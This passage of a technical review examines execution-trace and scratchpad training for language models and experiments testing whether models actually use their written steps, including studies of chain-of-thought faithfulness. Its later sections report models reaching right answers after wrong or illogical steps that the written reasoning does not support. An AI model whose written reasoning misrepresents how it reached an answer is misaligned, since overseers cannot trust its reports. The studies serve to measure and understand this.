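Few functions in either benchmark run for more than 100 lines, so Armengol-Estapé and colleagues added three programs that can run for any length of time, depending on the input. The first repeatedly halves a number if it's even, or triples it and adds one if it's odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1 (the Collatz sequence). The second is a binary counter with four True/False variables. The third calculates Fibonacci numbers. The inputs were nine numbers from 4 to 3,038, but the Fibonacci program used only the five smallest.

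| What the model writes | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full record | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact record | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic, one line | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic, up to ten lines | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

The full record never succeeded on a run longer than 88 lines, but the compact record succeeded on runs of up to 479 lines. The one-line dynamic model got the counter right for an input of 3,038, which required 14,055 consecutive correct steps.

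Some failures were inevitable because the full and compact records could not fit in the context window. For an input of 457, the counter runs for 2,118 lines, so a window of 8,192 tokens leaves fewer than four tokens per line. For inputs like this, the comparison shows how much room each format needs rather than how well a model keeps track of a long history.

The 14,055 steps are also much easier than typical Python. A model can make no more than about one error in 20,000 steps to have an even chance of completing them all, whereas the same model made about one error in every 27 steps on CruxEval. The counter repeats a few simple operations on four True/False values, and only the loop's count keeps growing. The result shows that a model can apply an easy step almost perfectly for as long as necessary if the prompt doesn't grow. However, the model failed on both Collatz and the counter for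 an input of 2,620, while succeeding for 3,038.

Jumping ahead worked on Collatz, where it cut the number of steps by about 60%, but not on the counter. When the researchers used the true states to search among the model's predictions, they found a correct path for all nine counter inputs. The model could therefore make enough correct jumps, but its confidence didn't distinguish them from the incorrect ones.

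### The format of Meta's Code World Model

Meta's Code World Model uses a format between the full and compact records. *CWM* describes states that list every local variable but replace unchanged values with two dots. Row 4 of the example would read m "..", best "..", x "3". Each state shows which variables exist, but the model has to get unchanged values from earlier states, as with the compact record. The format leaves out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

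The two dots keep states short. On CruxEval, the average state took 11.7 tokens and the average line of code took 11.2, so removing the states entirely would shorten a trace by only about half. A whole trace averaged 497 tokens.

The Code World Model got about 97% of the states, about 97% of the lines of code and 88.0% of the final answers right. The compact 8-billion-parameter model got far fewer final answers right, 79.7%, but the Code World Model has four times as many parameters and trained on 400 times as many functions. Meta didn't compare its format with others, so these results don't show whether the two dots contributed to the improvement.

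Even after training on traces, the model still needed to write them out. When Meta's team had it jump from the function call straight to the return value within the trace format, it scored 58.1%, below the 66.6% it reached when asked only for the output.

### Where the Code World Model's traces go wrong

Rahmani found that the model made errors more often on string outputs than on other outputs. On CruxEval, strings made up 46% of all outputs but 73% of the model's errors. On HumanEval, they made up 17% of outputs and 44% of errors.

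Rahmani tested chains of simple functions, each taking the previous one's result, to separate the effect of strings from that of program structure. With numbers, lists and other non-string values, the model got all 70 chains of five functions right. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% for chains of two to 25% for chains of five. The model was 95.3% accurate on the string functions one at a time, so if errors were independent, it should have got about 79% of the five-function chains right. Rewriting the failed programs to expose more intermediate values raised accuracy only from 25% to 28%.

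Rahmani blames tokenization. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they are grouped into other tokens, so a model can't find the separator by looking for its token. This would explain why a complete record of the state doesn't help, because the text contains the whole string but not its characters as separate tokens. Nye's addition format avoided the problem by putting spaces between digits. Rahmani didn't retrain the model with one token per character, which would test this explanation directly. The chains may also produce strange strings that are harder than those in the single-function test.

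On long runs, the model had more trouble choosing the next line than updating the state. Rahmani used programs that rearrange the values of five variables up to 128 times. Each line changes several variables at once, and the trace shows the result. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step and the model wrote only the states, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps, or about 99.9% per step if errors are independent. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) similarly looks for the first wrong statement in reasoning models' simulations.

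These programs have no loops or branches, so the model only has to copy the next line from the program. But the lines look alike and the trace has no line numbers, so the model may lose track of its position in the program, for much the same reason as a dynamic model without an iterator position. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' instruction-level states include this position. Adding line numbers to the Code World Model's traces would show whether that helps. Line numbers might not fix every error, since in Rahmani's printed example the model wrote a line that isn't in the program.

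### Records that skip most of the run

A model can also shorten a trace by skipping steps. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) trained models on debugger commands. One command moves to the next line without showing what happens inside a function call. Others jump to the end of the current function or to the next time a chosen line runs. In the program above, a jump to the `return` line would replace eight rows with one.

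Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state with more than 90% accuracy for each of the main commands. It scored 83.2% on CruxEval outputs, compared with 87.7% for the Code World Model's line-by-line traces. Each command specifies a place in the program, so the model doesn't have to choose how far to jump, unlike the models that jumped up to ten lines. It still has to compute the skipped steps without writing them down, so jumping over a long loop is hard in the same way as direct prediction.

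*CodeAlchemy* (2026) has programs log selected events instead of every line. One pattern records a running total only when it has grown by more than 500 since the last checkpoint, so a model has to follow the total through the unrecorded steps. The dataset has 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages, with about 5,700 tokens per pair. The pipeline runs each file three times to remove programs that behave unpredictably. This check and the removal of empty traces eliminate about 75% of files. Rahmani gives a reason for caution about such sparse records: in concurrent work, transformers lost track of the state faster than recurrent networks when traces showed it less often.

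### Effects on other coding tasks

Getting better at executing code has brought small or inconsistent gains on other tasks. Besides the small changes in code writing, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that compact traces raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 66.3% to 67.5%, while one-line dynamic traces lowered it to 65%. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, fine-tuned three models to repair programs with traces in the prompt, in several formats including full and compact ones. No format gave consistent gains in writing code. Models without traces did best in seven of nine comparisons on that task, but in five of those the winner was the original model before any fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may have lowered the scores. Explaining the traces in ordinary language improved code repair by only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points,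 though the researchers report that a GPT-4o version of these explanations consistently helped with reasoning about code. Their models also read traces as extra information rather than learning to write them. The format may be part of the problem. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues that training on raw traces may make a model worse at other reasoning tasks, and so translates them into ordinary language. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* reports a clearer benefit from such translations, which raised a 7-billion-parameter model's CruxEval score from 48.5% to 75.5% with no loss on standard coding tests. After reinforcement learning on both writing programs and predicting outputs, models could simulate their own candidate solutions on sample tests and submit the one that seemed to pass the most, which improved results on programming contests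 by up to 5.5 percentage points.

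## Tests that corrupt or remove the written steps

Suppose a researcher changes the carry in line 2 of Nye's trace for 29 + 57 from 1 to 0, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. The model answers 76 if it uses the written carry and 86 if it recomputes the carry from the question. Any other answer suggests that the change has disrupted the model more generally.

When the model writes the tens digit, it can read the carry from line 2 or recompute it from the 9 and the 7, which are still visible in the question and in line 1. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these methods, because the written carry in every training trace is correct and both methods therefore lead to the same predictions. Only a trace with a mistake in it would show which one the model uses.

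The network probably learns to either recompute a carry or read it from the scratchpad, whichever is easier, and that can differ from sum to sum. Recomputing the carry in 29 + 57 takes only the ones column. In 2995 + 1007, the tens and hundreds columns both add up to 9, so the carry into the thousands depends on the ones digits. A model might recompute the first carry and read the second, so the test needs to alter the written steps of many sums, including hard ones.

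If the question were deleted and the model saw only line 2, it would have to use the written carry. But such an input would be unlike any in training, and that could cause a wrong answer instead. The dynamic scratchpad for Python avoids this problem because it leaves out the earlier states in both training and testing. If someone changed a variable in the current state, the model would have little information from which to recover the old value.

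### Removing the scratchpad

When Nye and colleagues retrained their scratchpad models to write only the answer, the models did no better than models never trained on traces. It seems that a model has to write the steps when it answers to benefit from scratchpad training.

The experiment removed both the values in the trace and the forward passes the model used to write them. The model could have needed either, so the experiment doesn't show what the steps contribute at that point.

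This result is also only weak evidence that scratchpad training can never help direct prediction. The second round of training may have overwritten what the model learned in the first, and removing the steps gradually works much better for multiplication. The models trained only on direct answers failed at every size, so the task may have been too hard for any benefit from scratchpad training to show. A model could have become better at carries and still got at least one digit wrong in nearly every long sum.

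### Training on random steps

Lee and colleagues kept the steps of the simplified scratchpad but replaced the answer digits (A), the carries (C) or both with random values throughout the training data. They left the final answers correct.

| Steps in the training data | What the model can use when it writes the answer |
|---|---|
| Correct A and C | The finished digits, which it only has to reverse, and the last carry |
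| Random C | The finished digits, but it has to work them out without written carries |
| Random A | The carries, so it can add each column separately |
| Random A and C | Only the question |

Random values in the written steps slowed learning, but the models still reached full accuracy with enough examples. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model can use the information in the steps but can also learn to add without it.

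Only the last row isolates the effect of extra tokens. With random carries, the A digits still give the answer from the ones place upwards, much as in the reverse format. The correct carries still break the sum into small independent parts when the A digits are random.

The result for that last row is surprising because the plain format never reached 100%. In both cases, the model has to write the highest digit of the answer first and the only useful values it can read are those in the question, so the order of the answer's digits can't explain the difference.

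The extra tokens in a scratchpad could help even when the values written there are random. A simplified scratchpad gives the model about eight times as many tokens to write. Training also adjusts the calculations at earlier positions to make the final answer more probable, so the network can learn to prepare the sum while it writes random values. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that meaningless filler tokens sometimes help because a model keeps intermediate results in its internal states at those positions. The spaces that made four-digit multiplication learnable for Satariyan's network may work the same way.

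The layout is another possible explanation for the gap between the plain format and random steps. The scratchpad examples labelled the input and the target, whereas the plain examples had no markers. These clearer boundaries might account for most of the gap, since dollar signs alone closed most of the gap between the plain and reverse formats. The amount of training could account for some of the rest. If the runs with random values used the same settings as the main scratchpad runs, they updated the network's weights ten times as often as the plain runs did.

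A fairer comparison would give every model the same markers and the same number of training steps, then put correct values, random values, a row of identical characters or nothing before the answer. If the identical characters worked as well as the random values, and both worked better than nothing, the extra forward passes would probably explain the improvement.

Three-digit addition is also an easy case, because even the plain model with dollar signs gets nearly all of it right. It's far from clear that random steps would help on a task where direct prediction fails almost completely, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers with a small network. The experiment shows that a network can learn three-digit addition without using the steps, but not that a network trained on correct steps ignores them. Such a network learns from fewer examples, which suggests that it does use them.

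### Swapped traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a similar experiment on a harder task. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from random weights to find a path through a maze. The traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. In a second training set, they paired each maze with its own correct path but with the trace from a different maze.

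The networks solved 10.0% of the mazes after training on paths alone, 79.9% after training with correct traces and 83.3% after training with swapped ones. On another type of maze, with randomly scattered walls, the model trained with swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained with correct ones. Direct prediction mostly fails on mazes, unlike in three-digit addition, but training with traces unrelated to the problem still helps at least as much as training with correct ones.

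Models trained on swapped traces may have done better than those trained on correct ones because they relied less on the trace. Traces in this task can run to thousands of tokens, and the models trained on correct traces often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit without finding a path. A model that has learned to find the path without its trace is unaffected when the trace goes wrong.

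Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes. Swapping a small share lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose again as the share approached 100%. They suggest that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. The dip also suggests that models use correct traces when they have them, since a few irrelevant traces should do little harm to a model that ignores all traces.

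The swapped traces were still real records of searches, with squares and distances in a sensible order, so they were not pure filler. Unlike an addition problem, a maze can also have several acceptable answers, and the scoring didn't require the shortest path. The comparison therefore can't show what happens in arithmetic, but it makes Lee's result seem less likely to be specific to easy sums.

### Removing the words and keeping the values

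Zhu and colleagues shortened multiplication traces while keeping every value. They deleted words such as "digit" and "carry", so that a line like `3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2` became `3*8 4 2`. Qwen-2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, did about as well when trained on the shorter traces as on the full ones, and in some cases better. If traces helped only by adding tokens, shortening them should have hurt performance.

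Another test replaced each digit-by-digit step with a single vector of 20 numbers, ten to mark the digit and ten to mark the carry. The model read and wrote these vectors in place of ordinary text. Its accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with the full trace, although it used far fewer forward passes.

The compression failed when a single step required too many operations. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a grid of numbers where the model must find the route with the largest total, moving only right or down. The trace gives the best total for every square. Each total needs one comparison and one addition, because the model takes the larger of the totals above and to the left and adds the number in the square. When they merged neighbouring totals into one vector, a step could require three such operations, and accuracy on totals of more than two digits fell to nearly zero.

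On these tasks, the model can do without most of the tokens if the values appear at short enough intervals. This is consistent with Lee's result. Correct values and extra forward passes may both make the same calculation easier, and Zhu and colleagues did not train any model on wrong values.

### Changing digits when there is no scratchpad

Even without a scratchpad, the earlier digits of a model's answer could affect the later ones. Lee and colleagues tested this separately from the experiment with random steps. They took models trained on correct plain or reverse answers, gave them a three-digit addition with the first two answer digits already filled in wrongly, and checked the third. The table gives the share of third digits that were exactly right for the original problem and the share that were within 1 of the right digit.

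| Change to the earlier digits | Plain: exact | Plain: within 1 | Reverse: exact | Reverse: within 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two digits replaced at random | 49.88% | 61.55% | 81.26% | 100% |
| Second digit changed by 1 | 99.85% | 100% | 90.47% | 100% |

A high score here means that the model ignored the incorrect digits. Whether it should do so depends on the format. In the plain format, the third digit of a three-digit answer is the ones digit, which long addition computes from the ones column of the question without using the answer's hundreds or tens digit. The plain model's score of 49.88% therefore suggests that it had learned connections that addition doesn't need.

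Some of these errors may come from the length of the answer. A plain answer that begins with 1 could be the start of a four-digit sum, whose third digit is the tens digit. But only about one in ten random pairs would have an answer that begins with 1, so most of the errors must have another cause. The model had also never seen answers so far from the correct sum, which may be why a change of 1 did almost no damage.

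In the reverse format, the third digit is the hundreds digit, and it depends on the carry from the tens column. All the reverse model's errors were off by exactly 1, as would happen if it added the hundreds digits correctly but sometimes got the carry wrong.

The two tens digits in the question determine that carry unless they add up to 9, which happens in about a tenth of random problems. A model that used the written tens digit only in those cases would therefore score at least about 90%, whatever that digit was. The 90.47% score after changes of 1 is consistent with this, but the 81.26% score after random changes is too low, so the written digits must also have affected carries that the model could have computed from the question.

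### Changing values in a multiplication trace

The altered carry in 8493 × 7, which led the model to write 59471, comes from a larger set of tests by Zhu and colleagues on four-digit multiplication. In each test, they replaced one number in a trace the model had written, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. The new number had as many digits as the old one and, if it had more than one, the same first digit. They counted a test as a success if the model's result was the one the procedure gives with the new number.

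Many multiplication tests succeeded, but more of the grid tests did. Shortcuts caused the largest group of multiplication failures, usually when a factor was 0 or 1. In other failures, the model wrote a partial product that didn't match its digits, copied a partial product wrongly into the final sum, or made a mistake in the addition. Only some of these failures suggest that the model bypassed the written value, since a model also fails the test if it uses an altered carry correctly but then adds two long numbers wrongly.

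The shortcuts fit the idea that a model recomputes where recomputing is easy. To multiply 7967 by 1, it can copy the number from the question without using the digits and carries in between. The model has no such shortcut on the grid, because recomputing a total means finding the best route to that square.

But the grid test may also be easier to pass. If the altered square is off the best route, the final total can stay the same, and a model that ignored the change would give the expected answer. The multiplication tests have a similar weakness, because one of the values the researchers could change was the final product in the last line, which the model only has to copy. Success rates for each type of value, counting only changes that alter the answer, would show more clearly which steps the model depends on.

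### Errors in worked solutions

Larger general-purpose models often correct a wrong value. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B on school word problems. They took each model's correct solutions, changed one important number in each, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Annotators then read every solution that still ended in the right answer and judged whether the model had corrected the error in the text.

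The table shows the results for GSM8K when the researchers added either 1 or 101 to the number.

| Model | Error | Right answer | Repair in the text | Silent recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 79.0% | 50.7% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97.8% | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 67.7% | 2.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89.7% | 1.8% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 31.7% | 2.6% | 29.2% |
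| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 79.3% | 7.0% | 72.3% |

Yee and colleagues call the repairs faithful and the silent recoveries unfaithful. The faithful category includes solutions in which the model openly admitted the error, redid the calculation without comment, or wrote the right number straight after the wrong one. In the silent recoveries, the wrong number stays in the text and the right answer follows anyway. These are restoration errors, like the answer 86 after a written carry of 0.

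All three models ignored or repaired large errors more often than small ones, so the size of a change affects the result of the test. The surrounding text also affects it. When the researchers replaced ten characters before the error with random ones, Claude's share of right answers on GSM8K rose from 69.5% to 98.6%, nearly all of it by silent recovery. A model may depend on a trace that looks normal but bypass one that looks damaged. Changing a carry from 1 to 0 is a good test in this respect because 0 is an ordinary carry value.

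Recovery also depended on the type of number that was wrong and how often the wrong value appeared. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered in 95.0% of cases when the error was in a number it could copy again from earlier in the text, and in 78.6% when the error was in a newly calculated number. When the researchers put the same wrong result in two places, recovery fell to 26.5%.

One of their examples contains both a propagation error and a restoration error. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in two places. The model continued from the second change and used the wrong value to calculate that Daisy had $173. In the final sum, it listed Samantha's money as the original $125 but kept Daisy's at $173, so it got $398 instead of $400.

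These models were trained on many kinds of text, probably including plenty of corrections, and they could solve many of these problems in more than one way. A small network trained only on correct addition traces has no examples of a carry being corrected, so it may recover from errors much less often.

### Hiding a step

Repetition also complicates the carry test. In Lee's detailed scratchpad, the first carry of 128 + 367 appears in the column's sum, 15, then as `C->1`, and then as `C=1` on the next line. A researcher who changes only the last of these leaves two correct copies for the model to read. If the model still gives the right answer, it may have ignored the altered carry but used the rest of the trace.

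Dalton (2026) found evidence of this kind of backup in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. He studied three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as they did addition in their own words. The first version had trained on example responses, the second had also trained on comparisons between better and worse responses, and the final one had gone through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

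Dalton hid parts of the written working by blocking attention to them in every layer, then let the model continue. Using only problems that the model otherwise got right, he counted how often this changed the answer digit in the relevant column. Hiding the statement that adds a carry to a column did little more damage than hiding a random statement. Also hiding the previous statement, where the model had calculated the carry, disrupted the final version significantly more than hiding a random pair. The model could apparently recover the carry from either statement when the other was hidden.

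Hiding both statements also changed digits outside the column that needed the carry and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not be the only cause. For the first version of the model, the difference from random pairs was within the margin of uncertainty.

Dalton also had each version answer after reading steps that another version had written. All three were more accurate with the final version's steps than with those of the other two. This shows that the content of the steps affects accuracy, but perhaps simply because the model can copy the sum when the steps already include it.

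Sensitivity to written carries didn't guarantee better answers, since a model that depends on its written steps also depends on any mistakes in them. Dalton kept the original working fixed and measured how much hiding a statement changed the probabilities of later tokens. Hiding statements about carries had a larger effect in the second and final versions than in the first. But only the final version was significantly more accurate when it wrote out its working than when it gave just the answer, by 6.2 percentage points.

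Changing the carry inside the network was much harder than hiding it in the text. Probes could recover carries from the model's internal states, so Dalton tried to swap those states between pairs of problems with different carries. A successful swap would change only one digit of the answer. A method that learns which part of the state to swap worked for 1.6% of 64 pairs in the first version and 12.5% in the final one. Replacing the whole state at eight tokens just before the calculation never worked. Such swaps worked far more often in Satariyan's small network, but that network only multiplied and could prepare each digit at a space. In Dalton's model, the carry may be spread over many positions, or the swaps may have missed the places where the model uses it.

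## What errors inside the traces show

Models also make mistakes that no researcher inserted. Checking each written step against the steps before it shows whether later steps follow correctly from those mistakes.

### The steps of 7 × 49 as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, treated each calculation as a graph, in which every value has lines connecting it to the values that produced it. For multiplication, the possible steps are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, taking the carry and joining digits together. A slightly simplified graph for 7 × 49 looks like this:

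```
7 × 9 = 63 ──┬── last digit 3 ────────────────────┐
             │                                    ├── 343
             └── carry 6 ──┐                      │
                           ├── 28 + 6 = 34 ───────┘
7 × 4 = 28 ────────────────┘
```

A value's layer is the length of the longest path to it from the question. Here 63 and 28 are in layer 1, the last digit and the carry are in layer 2, 34 is in layer 3, and 343 is in layer 4.

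The terms local, propagation and restoration error come from this work. The table shows two ways a trace could continue after a wrong carry.

| Step | Correct value | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Last digit of 63 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Carry from 63 | 6 | 5 (local error) | 5 (local error) |
| 28 plus the carry | 34 | 33 (propagation error) | 34 (restoration error) |
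| Join the digits | 343 | 333 (propagation error) | 343 (no label) |

The last line of trace B fits none of the categories. It isn't fully correct, because that requires every earlier value to be right too, and it isn't one of the three types of error, because joining 34 and 3 does give 343. A model that recovers from a mistake therefore produces one restoration error, followed by right values that fit no category.

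A correct step can also produce a right value from a wrong one. If the model wrote 7 × 9 = 53 instead of 63, the last digit would still be 3. That 3 counts as a propagation error under the definitions, even though it is the right digit and the model derived it correctly from 53.

### Errors in deeper layers

Dziri and colleagues counted each type of error layer by layer, for GPT-3 fine-tuned on scratchpads and GPT-4 prompted with a few worked scratchpads. In both models, almost all values in the early layers were fully correct, but the share fell sharply towards zero in the deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. The researchers conclude that the models can perform single steps, perhaps because they have memorized them, but can't combine them into a correct calculation.

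A model that follows the procedure but makes occasional errors would produce much the same pattern. If each step has a 2% chance of error, a value that depends on 100 steps is fully correct only about 13% of the time. The propagation errors even suggest that the model was following the procedure, because they are correct steps applied to wrong values it had already written. The pattern is good evidence that the models made errors too often for long calculations and rarely corrected them, but weaker evidence that they had learned no procedure.

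Some of the errors may also come from sampling. Dziri and colleagues, like Kasliwal, sampled each token from the model's probabilities, so a model that gave two digits similar probabilities would sometimes output the less likely one.

Restoration errors were common in the other two tasks Dziri and colleagues studied. One was a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. The other was to choose the numbers in a list that give the largest total, without choosing two neighbours. For the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the answer is 3 and 5. Dziri and colleagues interpret the restoration errors as a sign of memorization. But many steps in the list task have only two possible results, such as whether to choose a number or whether the next one is still available, so a model that guesses after a mistake would get half of these right. A restored digit in a multiplication is harder to explain by chance, because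 a digit has ten possible values.

### Right answers after wrong steps

Restoration errors were near zero for multiplication, yet Dziri and colleagues report that 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems followed a trace with at least one error. This result concerns the model trained on scratchpads, which had seen nothing larger than three digits by two. (The model trained to answer directly had seen four-by-two problems.)

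The two findings are compatible because they have different denominators. The 82.3% is a share of the correct answers, while the restoration rate is a share of all the values in a layer, including those in the many traces that ended in a wrong answer. If perfect traces are rare, a few recoveries can account for most of the correct answers.

A formula that Dziri and colleagues use in a proof about accumulating errors makes this easier to see. Imagine a calculation as a single chain of steps. Let sₙ be the chance that step n has the right value, ε the chance of a slip when the previous value was right, and c the chance of returning to the right value when it was wrong. Then:

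sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As the chain gets longer, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues argue that c is usually much smaller than ε, and that long calculations therefore almost always fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 10%, c is 2% and the chain has 33 steps. Then 3.1% of the traces would be perfect and 17.9% would end in the right value, so about 83% of the right answers would follow an error, even though restoration errors would make up less than 2% of the values at any step. The steps in real multiplication branch, so the formula fits them only loosely. Still, a figure like 82.3% could arise even if the model rarely ignored its working.

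If the researchers rounded normally, 82.3% implies at least 62 correct answers, 51 of them following an error. If they cut off the extra decimals instead, there could be as few as 17, with 14 following an error. They used 500 test problems for each task, so 62 correct answers would be 12.4% if all 500 were of this size. With 62 answers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so flawed traces would still clearly outnumber perfect ones among the correct answers.

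### Memorized products, digit shortcuts and repeated values

Dziri and colleagues suggest that before fine-tuning, the model had seen many multiplication questions with their answers but few with the intermediate steps, so it could recall the right answer even after writing incorrect steps. But there are 810,000 ways to pair a four-digit number with a two-digit one, and ordinary text seems unlikely to contain most of these multiplications often enough for a model to memorize them.

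A model could make some recoveries by knowing only smaller products. To multiply a number by a two-digit number, the trace first multiplies it by each of the two digits. If a model can already multiply a four-digit number by a single digit, it may write the correct partial product even after a mistake in the steps leading up to it. There are 81,000 such products, and Liu and Low's LLaMA model learned to find them without written steps. Asking the same GPT-3 model for the partial products and for the whole products, both without written steps, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

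Shortcuts based on a few digits can't explain these answers on their own. Dziri and colleagues used information theory to predict which shortcuts a model might learn. Their measure, relative information gain, is I(X; Y) / H(Y), the mutual information that Zhao and colleagues also used, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer digit Y. It is 1 when the known digits X determine Y completely. For two four-digit numbers, the results are:

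| Digits known from the question | Answer digit | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of each number | Last | 1.000 |
| First digit of each number | First | 0.793 |
| Last digit of each number | Second to last | 0.101 |
| First digit of each number | Second | 0.088 |

Only the first and last digits of the answer are therefore easy to predict. Models learned such patterns with and without scratchpads, along with the answer's approximate size and number of trailing zeros. This explains how a wrong answer can look plausible. But the product of a four-digit and a two-digit number has five or six digits, so a model that could predict only the first and last would have to guess the other three or four, with at best about a one in a thousand chance of getting them all right.

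A more mundane explanation is that the trace repeats its intermediate results. For 35 × 90, it computes 9 × 5 = 45 and (3 × 9) + 4 = 31, then joins the digits into a partial product, B=315. The last paragraph of the trace repeats B=315, shifts it to 3150, and writes a final sum that contains both numbers again. If the model miscopies a number once, correct copies remain nearby. Yee and colleagues therefore expected models to recover most often from copying errors.

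The scoring may also have counted harmless steps as errors. Dziri and colleagues treat any value that doesn't appear in the true graph as incorrect, so an otherwise sound trace could be marked as flawed because of one unnecessary step. A model might well add such a step when writing its first traces for four-digit numbers. Repeated values and harmless extra steps seem more likely than 810,000 memorized products, but confirming that would require recording where each flawed trace returned to correct values.

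Dziri and colleagues also argue for memorization by checking how often the complete calculation leading to each value had appeared in the training data. It had appeared much more often for problems the model got right, which they take as a sign that the model matches fragments of familiar calculations. But they looked up the calculations the model wrote, mistakes included. The training traces were all correct, so a calculation containing a wrong value could hardly have appeared there. Some of the difference would therefore exist whatever method the model used. A fairer test would look up the correct calculation for every problem, including those the model got wrong.

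### The search in newer models

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) looked for restoration errors, in which a later step silently corrects an earlier mistake, in five models from 2024. The models solved three sets of problems in numbered steps, in their own words: 8,792 school word problems from GSM8K, 12,500 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, and 1,761 mathematics and physics questions from MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the working of the correct answers and flagged these errors, ignoring mistakes in steps that the model never used.

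| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04% | 1.97% | 0.94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12% | 2.07% | 2.14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.01% | 1.85% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.08% | 1.14% | 0.70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |

These figures, like the 82.3%, are shares of the correct answers. Arcuschin and colleagues found no evidence of restoration errors except those probably due to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the problems in training. All three problem sets were public before most of the models' training cutoffs.

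The direct evidence for contamination is weak. Two other models could recall details of old problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. This makes it plausible that models also remember benchmark answers, but it doesn't show that the flagged responses came from memory.

Some of the printed examples look more like slips than recalled answers. In one, a man has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o first writes the number left as the nonsensical y = 2 × y, then two steps later writes y = 2 × 70 = 140. It seems to have interpreted the problem correctly throughout and miswritten the first equation. In another, Llama writes that someone must stand at least one foot beyond a dragon's flames and never uses that number again. According to the checker's own comment, the claim plays no role in the calculation, so by the stated rule the checker should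 not have flagged the response. The percentages are best read as a rough screening result.

The low rates are also consistent with the 82.3%. The newer models solved roughly 75% to 87% of the MATH problems, so most of their right answers could have come from correct reasoning. The fine-tuned GPT-3 was tested on a problem size absent from its training data, where perfect traces were probably rare. Arcuschin and colleagues also excluded mistakes in unused steps, whereas Dziri and colleagues counted any error in the graph. A comparison would need to test the same models on increasingly difficult problems, using one definition of an error.

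Unsupported answers do appear on harder problems. Arcuschin and colleagues tested six models on 215 Putnam problems and looked for plainly illogical steps that led to the right answer. One problem was to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct answer, n = 1, but its reasoning didn't rule out larger values. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed after "careful examination" that there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

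The argument here has a gap that a checker comparing values would miss. This isn't a restoration error, because no wrong value gets replaced. Such steps appeared even on the 2024 exam, where the researchers' method flagged 17 cases and a manual review confirmed 14. That exam took place after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized the answers, though they may have guessed them.

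### Flawed traces in Nye's Python results

With MBPP data alone, 73% of the right answers in the per-example MBPP results that Nye and colleagues report came without a right trace. Answer accuracy was 24.6% and trace accuracy was 6.7%. Because a right trace includes the right output, the difference of 17.9 percentage points is the share of examples with a right answer but a wrong trace.

The table gives this share for three of the training sets. The next column shows how often a flawed trace still ended in the right answer, and the last column gives the accuracy of the model trained to predict outputs directly from the same programs.

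| Training data | Right answers without a right trace | Flawed traces with a right answer | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 73% | 19% | 22.0% |
| MBPP + model-written programs | 25% | 12% | 12.3% |
| All sources | 9% | 7% | Not tested |

The 73%, 25% and 9% are upper limits on the share of right answers that don't follow from what the model wrote, because many flawed traces can still lead validly to the right answer. Suppose a program stores the length of a word in a variable and never uses that variable. If the model writes 6 instead of 7 for the length, the error can't affect the output. The same is true of a wrong value that the program replaces before using it.

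Later steps can also use a wrong value and still reach the right result. If a function returns whether x is greater than 5, a model that records x = 9 instead of x = 8 will still return True. Each step after the mistake follows from the one before. Similarly, a model that computes 63 instead of 53 will still get the last digit right. Many MBPP functions return True, False or a small number, so this could happen fairly often.

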